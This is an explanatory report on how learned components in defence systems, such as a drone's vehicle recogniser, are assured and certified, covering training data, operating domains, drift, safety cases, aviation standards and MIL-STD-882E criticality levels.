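# Assurance and Certification of Learning Systems in Safety-Critical Defence Applications

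## Learning systems and certification: the basic ideas

A learning system has at least one function produced by training on data rather than by programmers writing rules. Armed forces use or test such systems to detect objects in surveillance imagery, to plan, and, more recently, to fly combat aircraft. In 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent had begun controlling a modified US Air Force F-16 in flight tests, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*. Shephard's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds* covers similar work on the French Rafale and the Swedish Gripen E.

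An authority normally has to certify an aircraft, a weapon or a control program before it enters service. The established route to certification depends on engineers being able to explain why each piece of software is there, which they cannot do for software produced by training. Research on the assurance of learning systems therefore looks for other grounds on which an authority could decide whether to certify a system, and for ways to tell when those grounds no longer hold.

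### From images to a trained model

A surveillance drone, for example, might fly along roads and send its operator pictures with every vehicle labelled as a tank, military truck or civilian vehicle. A component called a vehicle recogniser chooses each label. It receives a patch of the camera image as a list of numbers (30,000 for a colour patch of 100 by 100 pixels) and returns a score for each possible label. The operator's screen shows the label with the highest score.

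The model that converts the input numbers into output scores is a mathematical formula with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Image recognition usually relies on a neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations that feed one another. Its parameters are the factors and offsets used at each step, and an image recogniser can easily have millions of them.

Training sets the parameters. Developers collect images and attach the correct label to each. A training program runs an image through the model, compares the scores with the correct label and calculates a penalty using a rule called the loss function. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, but people do decide which mistakes get the largest penalties, and that decision affects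 safety. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide by the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives the example of a road-sign reader, for which mistaking a stop sign for a 50-mile-an-hour limit is an error to avoid above most others. For the drone, developers might make the penalty for labelling a bus as a tank twenty times the penalty for confusing a tank with a military truck.

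After training, developers normally fix the parameters, and the result is called a frozen model. The recogniser that contains it is the learned component of a larger system, which also includes the camera, flight software, radio link and operator.

Good scores on the training images are weak evidence that a model generalises, meaning that it performs well on images that played no part in development, because it may have fitted peculiarities of the training images. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report, describes a measure of generalisation called the generalisation gap. This is the difference between the model's performance on everything it will meet in use and its performance on the training data. Engineers can't know the first quantity, so they estimate it from performance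 on images they kept back. If the recogniser mislabels 1% of the training images and 4% of the held-back images, the estimated gap is 3 percentage points. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the held-back images resemble those the drone will later collect.

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive better known as JSP 936 Part 1, requires teams to produce training data, test data that developers use to judge when training has gone far enough, and verification data that a separate team uses to check the finished model. Agogino and colleagues call the second of these "validation data" and use "test data" for the later evaluation. A supplier who reports 96% "on test data" may therefore be offering rather weak evidence if the term is used in the MOD's sense, or fairly strong evidence if it is used in Agogino and colleagues'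 sense.

### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Verification means checking a system against its written requirements, and validation means checking it against what its users need. Suppose a recogniser is required to label at least 95% of vehicles correctly in daylight. An independent team measures 97%, so the system passes verification. It still fails validation, although the test was sound, because its operators fly mostly at dusk.

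Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the properties its makers claim for it. Dstl stresses that assurance is not a guarantee. It requires a deliberate search for evidence against those claims, and people who find none have probably not looked hard enough. Engineers usually set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Assurance comes in degrees, whereas certification is a formal yes-or-no decision by an authority that a given configuration meets stated requirements for a stated use. The certificate covers only that configuration and use.

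Confidence in a system can concern its safety, its security or its mission performance. The British defence standard that MOD cites defines safety as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. The directive distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects, so a missile can count as safe. Security concerns interference by an adversary and the loss or corruption of data. Mission performance, or effectiveness, is how far the system achieves what the mission requires.

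A system can have one of these properties without another. If the drone only helps to choose targets, a recogniser that labels every vehicle "civilian" will never prompt an attack on a bus. But it is useless for finding targets, and it becomes dangerous once a convoy relies on the same drone to warn of tanks ahead. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, describes how separate reviews can miss such connections. For example, a penetration-testing team looks for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable enough. The robot passes both reviews, though neither examines whether someone could alter its camera input to cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The paper therefore defines assurance to cover both intended outcomes and unacceptable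 risks.

### How engineers trace conventional software

The best-known approach to certifying software comes from civil aviation, and MOD advises its programmes to adopt civil standards where possible and to consult military ones for additional defence requirements. The civil guidance for airborne software is DO-178C. Its first edition dates from 1982, and regulators recognised the current one in 2013 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Engineers refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, which state what the software has to do, and then into low-level requirements, which state how it will do it. Programmers then write code to the low-level requirements.

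The drone's return-home function illustrates the method. The system requirement is that the drone land at its base with energy to spare. A high-level requirement might be to command a return when the battery holds less than the energy needed for the flight home plus 10%. The low-level requirement would then be to multiply the distance to base by the energy use per kilometre and by 1.1 once a second, and compare the result with the battery reading. If the base is 20 kilometres away and the drone uses 10 watt-hours per kilometre, the threshold is 220 watt-hours. A tester sets the battery reading to 221 watt-hours and then to 219, and the return command must appear only in the second case.

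Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, explains that engineers must trace these links in both directions, from every system requirement that software will implement down to code, and from every piece of code back up to a requirement. If a line of code has no requirement behind it, either the code is unnecessary or a requirement is missing. Coverage analysis then compares the tests with the requirements and with the structure of the code.

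Even here the proof has a limit. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C and observed that it ultimately relies on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If a 10% reserve is too small in a headwind, the software can satisfy every requirement and the drone will still come down short of its landing site.

### Where learning breaks the chain

Put the two functions of the drone side by side and the trouble appears in the third row.

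| Level | Return-home function (programmed) | Vehicle recogniser (learned) |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The drone lands at base with energy to spare | The operator gets a correct label for each vehicle |
| High-level requirement | Command a return at the energy needed plus 10% | Choose the correct label in at least 95% of cases |
| Low-level requirement | Distance × consumption × 1.1, once a second | None that anyone can write |
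| Implementation | A few lines of code | Millions of parameters |
| Check | Tests on either side of the threshold | Error rate on independent images |

A low-level requirement for the recogniser would have to state which arrangements of pixels represent a tank. Developers turned to training because they could not state that. MOD says in paragraphs 138 to 148 of the directive that with AI, and machine learning in particular, traceability in both directions is often lost at this low-level stage. Nobody can say what an individual parameter is for. If the recogniser fails a test, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the developers change the data or the training and try again.

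The break affects only some requirements. Engineers can still break down a requirement that the recogniser return its scores within a fifth of a second, or reject an image of the wrong size, into low-level requirements in the usual way, and MOD wants them to document and trace these as they would for any software. For behaviour that comes from training, the directive instead requires the team to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

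Much of the specification is therefore expressed through data requirements. For the recogniser, these might specify the number of images of each vehicle type, the heights and angles from which they are taken, the seasons, the share of vehicles that are half hidden, and the camera, which should have the same characteristics as the drone's. Rare vehicles may need more images than their real frequency suggests. The high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed across it. Teams must also carry out a hazard analysis, which should cover the ways data can be wrong, and report any new hazards to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system.

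This link is weaker than the one it replaces. A reviewer can check a line of code directly against a written requirement, but a collection of images can satisfy every item on the list and still contain an unintended regularity. If most of the tanks in the images stand on churned mud, for example, mud may raise the model's score for "tank". MOD warns, in connection with synthetic data, that AI can respond to different features of the data than a person would.

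Agogino and colleagues, writing about civil aviation, reach a similar view. They find that the usual kind of traceability is hard to establish for some functions, including perception, and that the usual performance measures do not readily relate to safety objectives. For example, if the drone labels 600 vehicles an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes six errors an hour. The number of accidents or unlawful attacks that might follow depends on things the accuracy figure does not measure: which vehicles the recogniser confuses, whether the operator has another source of information, and whether the errors come singly or in runs, as they may when the camera follows one oddly loaded lorry for ten minutes.

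MOD acknowledges that the substitute is incomplete. For systems with major or higher risk, it wants a recorded and agreed argument for using AI rather than another approach, and teams must not adopt AI if the assurance itself is too uncertain. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools were still in development.

### The operating domain

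Every accuracy figure for the recogniser applies to a particular set of conditions. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system has been shown to perform acceptably. Official texts call it the operational design domain, a term that obscures the difference between intended and demonstrated conditions. Agogino and colleagues define the domain by the inputs for which engineers design the behaviour, whereas the MOD directive defines the approved domain as the environment in which the team has demonstrated acceptable performance. If designers intend the recogniser for all of northern Europe but have evidence only for summer, the approval can cover only summer.

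The domain might specify daylight, heights of 100 to 500 metres, no snow, one model of camera and twelve types of vehicle. The system can still make errors within this domain, and nobody should expect reliable results outside it. MOD nevertheless requires teams to demonstrate that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain, because drones can be blown off course and snow can fall early. Products from the civil market need particular care because their makers may have designed them for a more benign domain.

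A list of permitted conditions is still not enough, because the overall error rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the recogniser mislabels 2% of vehicles in the open and 20% of those under trees, and both conditions belong to the domain. In the trials, one vehicle in ten stood under trees, so the overall error rate was 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In a wooded region where six in ten stand under trees, the rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%. The error rate more than triples even though the model is the same and both conditions are within the approved limits. This is a good reason for the directive to require data distributions as well as a description of the context.

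### Three ways reliability can change

In the woodland case, the model is frozen but the conditions it operates in change. Vehicles, terrain or season differ from those in the data, or the drone's lens slowly clouds over. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance drift. The configuration still matches the certificate, but the evidence behind the certificate comes from conditions that no longer hold.

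People can also replace or retrain the model. The drone's operators send back images from the woodland, developers train on them, and the fleet receives a new frozen model. The new model may do better under trees but worse in the open. After such an update, MOD requires tests of existing as well as new behaviour, partly to rule out catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on new data. Dstl advises new tests after any change of data, algorithm or hardware, noting that the hardware on a vehicle may store numbers less precisely than the hardware used for training.

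Lastly, the model can learn in service, meaning that its parameters change while the drone is in operational use. Two drones that left the factory with identical recognisers may then differ after a month over different roads, and neither is still the configuration that the authority examined. Engineers also call this online learning, but Agogino and colleagues use that term for any training in which examples arrive one after another, which can happen entirely in a laboratory before approval.

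The US civil aviation regulator, the FAA, mainly distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays static in use, and "learning" AI, and wants separate assurance methods for them. It holds that developers can assure a learned system during design and validation, Urban Air Mobility News reports. It also warns that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The distinction is sound for the model itself, but it can mislead if it suggests that a frozen model needs no further attention, because the conditions in which the model operates can still change. Kapusta and colleagues make any declaration of assurance depend on continued work to maintain it, and the British Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners treats assurance as a repeating cycle, according to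 Whittaker in *AI and Defence*.

Freezing a recogniser also carries a risk, because its performance may get worse even while its certificate stays valid. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, by US Navy researchers Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), argues that many deep learning models need continual learning just to maintain their initial performance in situations they have not met before.

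### What defence adds

Civil aviation and road transport share most of these problems, but defence systems also face an opponent. A tank commander who learns that the drone's recogniser does badly under trees will park under trees, and the error rate in the example then moves towards 20%. Test statistics assume that the trial conditions are a fair sample of later use, but an adversary can influence those later conditions. Opponents can also paint vehicles, build decoys or tamper with training data.

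Data are also scarce. An army may have thousands of pictures of its own trucks but only a few dozen of an enemy's newest vehicle, most of them taken at parades. Kapusta and colleagues note that testing can require more data than anyone could feasibly collect. Secrecy reduces the supply further. Under the MOD directive, a model must be classified at least as highly as the data behind it, and possibly higher if the combined data reveal more than the individual items do. This limits how many outsiders can examine the model and makes independent checking harder to arrange. Realistic trials are few because there is no combat to observe in peacetime, and simulated images help only if the recogniser responds to them as it would to real ones.

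Many civil machines can also handle uncertainty by stopping. This can be unsafe even on the road, and Dstl gives the example of a vehicle that stops on a level crossing. Stopping is more often unsafe or impossible in military use. A drone that cannot hover cannot stop in mid-air. If a drone's image recogniser withholds its labels whenever an image looks unfamiliar, it may leave a convoy below without warning just as an unfamiliar vehicle approaches. An empty screen could then be the most dangerous output, because the convoy may take it to mean that the road is clear. MOD therefore asks teams to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe", by falling back to a harmless state, or "fail operational", by continuing its task in some form.

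## The safety case: what has to be argued and shown

A reviewer of programmed software can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. This isn't possible for a learned component, so its developers have to give the reviewer other reasons to accept it, usually in a safety case. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

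### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system that could be false, such as "the recogniser misses at most one tank in 100 in daylight". Evidence is a record that bears on a claim, such as the report of a test flight. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. It must justify expecting the low error rate on the test flights to continue on next month's missions. Engineers can easily leave the argument out because the connection seems obvious to them after running the test.

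An assumption is something the argument depends on but does not establish, for example that ground crew clean the lens before each flight. A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. It may contradict the claim, as a new trial with many missed tanks would. It may discredit the evidence, for example if the test images came from the same flights as the training images. Or it may show that sound evidence supports the claim only weakly, as when a system tested in July will be used in December. *Defeater Cards*, a 2026 paper, deals with how to characterise and manage defeaters.

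Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. The main claim is at the top, and they split it into narrower claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. Context and assumptions are attached to the claims they affect. Because many cases have a similar structure, engineers also reuse patterns, which are trees with blanks for the details of a particular system.

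### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for learned components. It has six stages, each of which must produce a set of documents and a section of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

The first stage, scoping, starts from the hazards of the whole car. Missing a stop sign could cause a collision, so the team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It also considers how many signs the car will meet, how many video frames show each one, and how much distance the car needs to brake. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. False detections must stay below 1% per frame, since a car that stops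 for no reason may be hit from behind, and position errors must stay within 1.2 metres. Scoping produces these requirements and descriptions of the component, the car and its environment. An explicit assumption of the argument is that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements.

The wording of such requirements matters. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that always misses one sign in twenty but always detects the rest can still reach a 95% detection rate.

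In the second stage, the team turns the requirements into quantities that developers can measure on a model. The example uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. The model must score at least 0.90 and maintain that score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The team must also produce evidence, from expert review or simulation, that a model meeting these requirements would satisfy those from the first stage. This is difficult because a good result on location can offset a poor result on missed signs in the combined score.

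The third stage concerns data. The team must write and justify data requirements, build separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, and record how it obtained the images. It must then show that the data are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign and complete across the listed conditions. In the example the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not occur on British roads. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the team needs images of every combination that can really occur. It finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones, so it must also argue that the synthetic rain is realistic enough.

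For the fourth stage, model learning, developers log the type of model they chose, the settings they tried and their reasons. They also produce internal test results. If several candidate models meet the requirements, the developers have to choose, for example, between one that misses fewer signs and one that gives fewer false detections.

Verification is the fifth stage. A team independent of the developers tests the chosen model on images that were not used in development, and must report the results and justify the images it used. Paterson and colleagues want the images to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, and want the people who gather them to think like adversaries. In the example, the testers add fog until the model's score falls below 0.90, then compare that amount of fog with what the car is expected to encounter. Mathematical proof can supplement the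 tests for some properties, although the available techniques cannot yet handle many networks of industrial size.

The last stage covers deployment. The team records what it has assumed about the car's hardware, software and surroundings, checks those assumptions and tests the component in place. The car's computer in the example stores the model's parameters at lower precision, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. It must also plan how to monitor the component in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, assured with AMLAS, whose use revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The system could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little of the tissue. This discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis from the first stage.

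### A safety case for the vehicle recogniser

Suppose an army wants to use the drone to warn supply convoys of tanks on the road ahead. The hazard is that a convoy drives on towards a tank that the recogniser has labelled as something else. Army staff decide that the drone may miss at most one tank in 100. The drone takes about ten images of each vehicle as it passes and sends a warning if at least three of them are labelled "tank". The requirement therefore applies to whole passes, and at least three images must be labelled "tank" on at least 99% of passes over a tank. A convoy meets about 200 civilian vehicles on a trip, and the staff will tolerate two false warnings per trip, so the drone may send false warnings on at most 1% of passes over civilian vehicles.

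The top claim is that the recogniser meets both limits when the army uses it to warn convoys within the operating domain described earlier. Five narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that meets both limits is safe enough to rely on | Hazard analysis and simulated convoy trips | Crews start to ignore warnings after two false ones |
| The images represent the operating domain | Counts by vehicle, height and season; checks on a sample of labels | Most tanks in the images stand on churned mud |
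| The developers chose a suitable model | Development log and internal test results | They saw the verification images before choosing |
| The model meets both limits on new images | Independent test: 3 misses in 500 passes over tanks, 6 false warnings in 1,000 passes over civilian vehicles | All three misses involve the enemy's newest tank |
| The model works equally well on the drone | The same test, repeated on the drone's own processor and camera | Vibration in flight blurs the images |

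The recogniser missed 3 of the 500 passes in the independent test, a miss rate of 0.6%, which is within the limit. But if only 20 of those passes were over the newest tank, and all three misses were among them, the miss rate for that tank would be 15%. The average would then be within the limit only because the other 480 passes were over older vehicles that the recogniser identifies reliably.

The team could try to remove this defeater by collecting more images and retraining, though an army may have few chances to photograph an enemy's newest tank. The team could instead change the system, for example by having the operator look at every large vehicle regardless of its label, or narrow the top claim to exclude the newest tank. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, but the drone would be less useful, and convoy commanders would have to know that they can't rely on the absence of a warning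 wherever the enemy has that tank.

The case also depends on things the recogniser's developers do not control, such as whether the drone flies far enough ahead for the convoy to stop in time. Paterson and colleagues accept that AMLAS cannot settle these things and must be combined with guidance on whole-system safety. According to *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence also expects teams to bring AI-specific risks into their broader safety cases.

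### The process-standard route

In civil aviation, a committee instead decides in advance what every developer must achieve and document, and an applicant gains approval largely by showing that it has met those objectives. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this approach learning assurance when it applies to learned components.

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to implementation and back up through testing. In 2020 EASA and the company Daedalean introduced a W, two Vs in a row. In the first V, developers set requirements, prepare data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the trained model on its real hardware and verify it again. These activities closely resemble the stages of AMLAS. However, a team using AMLAS has to argue in each case that its activities were enough, whereas a team following a standard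 can rely for much of that on the judgement of the committee that wrote it.

The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, comes from a joint committee of two industry bodies, EUROCAE (working group WG-114) and SAE International (G-34). It treats the model and the data processing it needs as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. For the drone, this would be the recogniser plus the software that crops and resizes each image. Existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft, and existing safety assessments determine how much harm a failure of the constituent could do.

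Publication has slipped repeatedly. An older version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and had to address about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE has since listed 31 December 2026 as the target, and the document was still a draft on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

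The first issue will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples. SAE International and EUROCAE also exclude information security, human factors and any component that needs more than level C, the middle of aviation's five grades of rigour. The level C limit rules out a learned component whose failure could by itself bring down an airliner. A second issue should add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. EUROCAE plans a report for June 2027 on what that would require.

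The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is a workable rule for deciding what to install on an aircraft, but it fits the drone less well. The drone's model was frozen, yet its error rate more than tripled over woodland, so whether it is "correct" depends on where the army flies it.

EASA's own rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

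EASA's non-binding guidance has moved faster. An edition published in June 2026 added reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", which EASA defines as operation with limited or no human intervention in real time. Neither addition permits learning in service. Developers can train an agent by trial and reward in a simulator and freeze it before approval, and a highly automated aircraft can run entirely on frozen models.

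A developer seeking approval in late 2026 therefore has no finished aviation standard for learned components to follow. The developer can still write a safety case, borrowing objectives from the draft standard. Once the standard is finished, the developer can offer compliance with it as evidence, provided the safety case also argues that the standard's objectives are sufficient for the intended military use.

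### What Airbus engineers found in two military cases

In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025), three Airbus Defence and Space engineers tried out the first V of the process on two hypothetical military systems, using a draft of ED-324. They concentrated on requirements and architecture, so their findings concern whether the process fits military work, not how well any model performed.

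One system finds a receiving aircraft, an F-15 or F-16, in images from a tanker's refuelling cameras. The engineers started with a requirement that it work under clear and cloudy skies. They refined this into four lighting conditions, sunny and cloudy mornings and sunny and cloudy afternoons, and required each to make up 25% of the main data sets. A reviewer can therefore trace the system requirement to the composition of the data, which restores some of the traceability that training removes. Such a chain can still fail at the last step. Here, the engineers propose to sort images into the four conditions by average brightness, which would hardly distinguish a cloudy morning from a cloudy afternoon.

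The other system resembles the vehicle recogniser. It finds vehicles, buildings and weapons in infrared images from a surveillance drone and shows them to an operator, who makes the decisions. Here the engineers accounted for deception by requiring decoys in 10% of the images in the main data sets and 40% of the images in the data sets for testing robustness.

They concluded that the process could be applied to both systems, but that military conditions undermine some of its assumptions. The main problem is secrecy. A customer may be unable to tell the developer where and how a system will fly, so the developer may define the wrong operating domain, collect the wrong data and verify the model against the wrong requirements. The result could be unsuitable even if every step followed the standard. The engineers suggest involving the customer in training and supplementing scarce real images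 with synthetic data, though synthetic data alone cannot correct a mistaken idea of the mission.

The other difficulty is that the enemy can use decoys and infrared jammers to change the conditions after approval, and an army may need to update its model more often than the draft standard's civil users would. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect that faster updates may require changes to the framework, and note that it does not address online learning.

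The study's list of military challenges omits a problem with its own safety assessment, which gave target recognition level E, the lowest grade, and required that it cause no safety repercussions. That may be reasonable for the safety of the drone as an aircraft, but it leaves out the risk to a convoy that relies on the system when it has failed to label a target, and to civilians in a bus that the system labels a military truck. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend following the learning assurance process, but for the sake of availability and mission effectiveness. A safety case for the same system would have to start from what people do with the labels, which would make such errors hard to overlook.

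### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case are trying to show that their system is safe, which invites confirmation bias. An author who sees 3 misses in 500 passes has met the target and has little reason to ask which tanks the recogniser missed. One remedy is to have other people look for defeaters, and AMLAS partly does this by separating verification from development. This works only if they can see the raw results and delay approval. Process standards have a similar weakness, because a developer can document that it met an objective without asking whether the objective was the right one.

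A second worry is that assessors will rubber-stamp the case. A full case for a real system may run to hundreds of pages, and a busy assessor may only check that every claim has a document attached. Patterns could make this worse by letting a team fill in the blanks of somebody else's argument, and Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. Still, an explicit case is more useful to a diligent assessor than a stack of test reports. The assessor can pick one claim, ask for the data behind it and look for a counterexample. The assessor can also ask which claims the team narrowed or abandoned. If there are none, the team probably didn't look very hard for defeaters.

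Competent assessors may also disagree about whether a case is acceptable. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions with stakeholders about using assurance cases to certify autonomous machinery. Its first finding is that objective criteria for an acceptable case are difficult to set, although ideally every auditor would reach the same result. Guidelines for structuring a case also differ, and auditors need deep expertise in both safety and data science. The project nevertheless favoured assurance cases, partly because they let people concentrate on what contributes to safety.

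An authority can reduce the disagreement by fixing some criteria beforehand. It might require the recogniser to meet its limit for every type of tank separately, which would settle the dispute over the 3 misses in 500. It cannot remove disagreement altogether, because two assessors may accept all the test results and still differ on whether a warning system that cannot recognise the newest tank is worth having. A standard with fixed objectives might produce more uniform decisions, but partly because assessors would not have to answer this question.

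None of this establishes that safety cases make learned components safer. Paterson and colleagues cite applications of AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts, which is good evidence that teams can use the method. They are still evaluating how effective it is, and their open questions include how to define precise safety metrics for a model and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. For the recogniser, this means explaining why 99% is the right figure and why the chosen images are enough.

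Similar difficulties arise with the British directive. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a structured review of the requirements in JSP 936 Part 1. It identifies eight areas where the directive is hard to put into practice, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Because they reviewed the directive's requirements, their findings indicate where projects are likely to struggle but do not measure how often projects have failed.

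The directive's monitoring requirement shows why adequacy is a problem. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that the directive requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". The convoy drone's team would have to decide whether that means after every flight or once a month, and then persuade an assessor that it had chosen correctly.

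## Assurance levels: how much confidence a function needs

An assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence a function needs, according to the harm its failure could cause. The vehicle recogniser needs more evidence if a wrong label could kill somebody than if it could only spoil a traffic survey. Setting the level beforehand is meant to reduce arguments between teams and assessors about whether the evidence is adequate.

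### What a level does not measure

Engineers assign an assurance level before they have any test results, so that they know what work to plan. The level is easily confused with risk, which combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. If the work goes well, it lowers the risk without changing the level.

An assurance level describes how carefully people developed and checked the software, not how often it fails. The recogniser would have missed the same 3 tanks in 500 passes whatever level the army had given it. A supplier who advertises software as "level A" does not thereby show that it rarely fails.

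Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person's decision, often raises the assurance level a function needs because nobody is there to catch a mistake. But a program that sorts old surveillance footage overnight can work alone and need almost no assurance. The timer that fires an ejection seat's rockets in sequence may be a few lines of ordinary code, yet it needs a great deal of assurance because the pilot has no time to correct a mistake.

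### The US criticality matrix

The American scheme comes from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. For most hazards, engineers assess risk by combining a severity category with a probability level. The worst severity category, catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability and losses of $10 million or more.

The Department of Defense treats software differently because it considers the failure probability of a single software function very hard to determine and rules out estimating it from historical data. Engineers instead use the degree of control that the software has. They combine this with severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

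| Control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
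| 4 Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | None of these | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the depth of analysis and testing. At index 4 the team runs safety-specific tests. At index 3 the tests must be in-depth, and the team also analyses the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. A team that skips any of the required work must record the software's contribution to risk as high at index 1, serious at 2, medium at 3 and low at 4. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a case for formally accepting the risk, so incomplete work does not automatically keep a system out of service.

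The reason for leaving out probability applies less well to learned components, because testers can measure the recogniser's error rate, which they usually can't do for programmed logic. But a risk assessment based on the 3.8% error rate from the trials would have been badly wrong over woodland.

MIL-STD-882E has no successor yet. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists an amended 882E dated 27 September 2023 as the current version. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) describes a Pentagon working group whose technical team had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a non-government one, and 882F would follow only if officials approved a revision.

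### Classifying the vehicle recogniser

Suppose the drone searches for targets. The recogniser labels each vehicle, and an operator studies the image and decides whether to request a strike. If the recogniser labels a bus as a tank and the operator believes it, the passengers may die, so the severity is catastrophic. Engineers applying 882E must consider harm to the public as well as to their own side. The label informs the operator's decision, and no strike happens unless the operator acts. That puts the recogniser in control category 4 and gives it index 3.

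Suppose the army arms the drone and lets it release a weapon whenever three of its ten images of a vehicle are labelled "tank". The severity is still catastrophic, but nobody can intervene between the third label and the weapon's release, so the control category and the index both become 1. The model is unchanged, but the team must add analyses of the design and the code, and the default rating for unfinished work rises from medium to high.

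A drone that only advises an operator can have the same index as an armed one. When the drone warns a convoy, the drivers must stop at once, and if it misses a tank, the harm can happen. This matches the second description in category 2, which gives index 1. If the convoy also had scouts ahead and a second sensor, the team might argue for category 3 and index 2. A function that "only advises an operator" can therefore be given any index from 3 to 1, and a team short of money has a reason to prefer the reading that gives 3.

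### Whether the operator's check earns the reduction

The lower index for the target-finding drone makes sense only if the operator catches most of the wrong labels. Say the drone passes over 10,000 civilian vehicles in a campaign and labels 1% of them as tanks. An operator with time and a second sensor might catch 95 of these 100 errors, leaving five buses or lorries in danger. An operator with eight seconds and the same blurred picture that the recogniser mislabelled might catch 50. Both arrangements fit category 4, although the second leaves ten times as many errors uncaught.

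The check is also one-sided, because the operator has reason to look more closely at an object labelled "tank" but not at a tank labelled "civilian".

MIL-STD-882E also ranks ways of reducing risk, starting with removing the hazard by design. Procedures and training are in the last group, along with signs and protective equipment, and the standard advises against relying on that group alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. An instruction to "check every label before requesting a strike" is a procedure, so it is odd that it could move a catastrophic hazard from index 1 to index 3.

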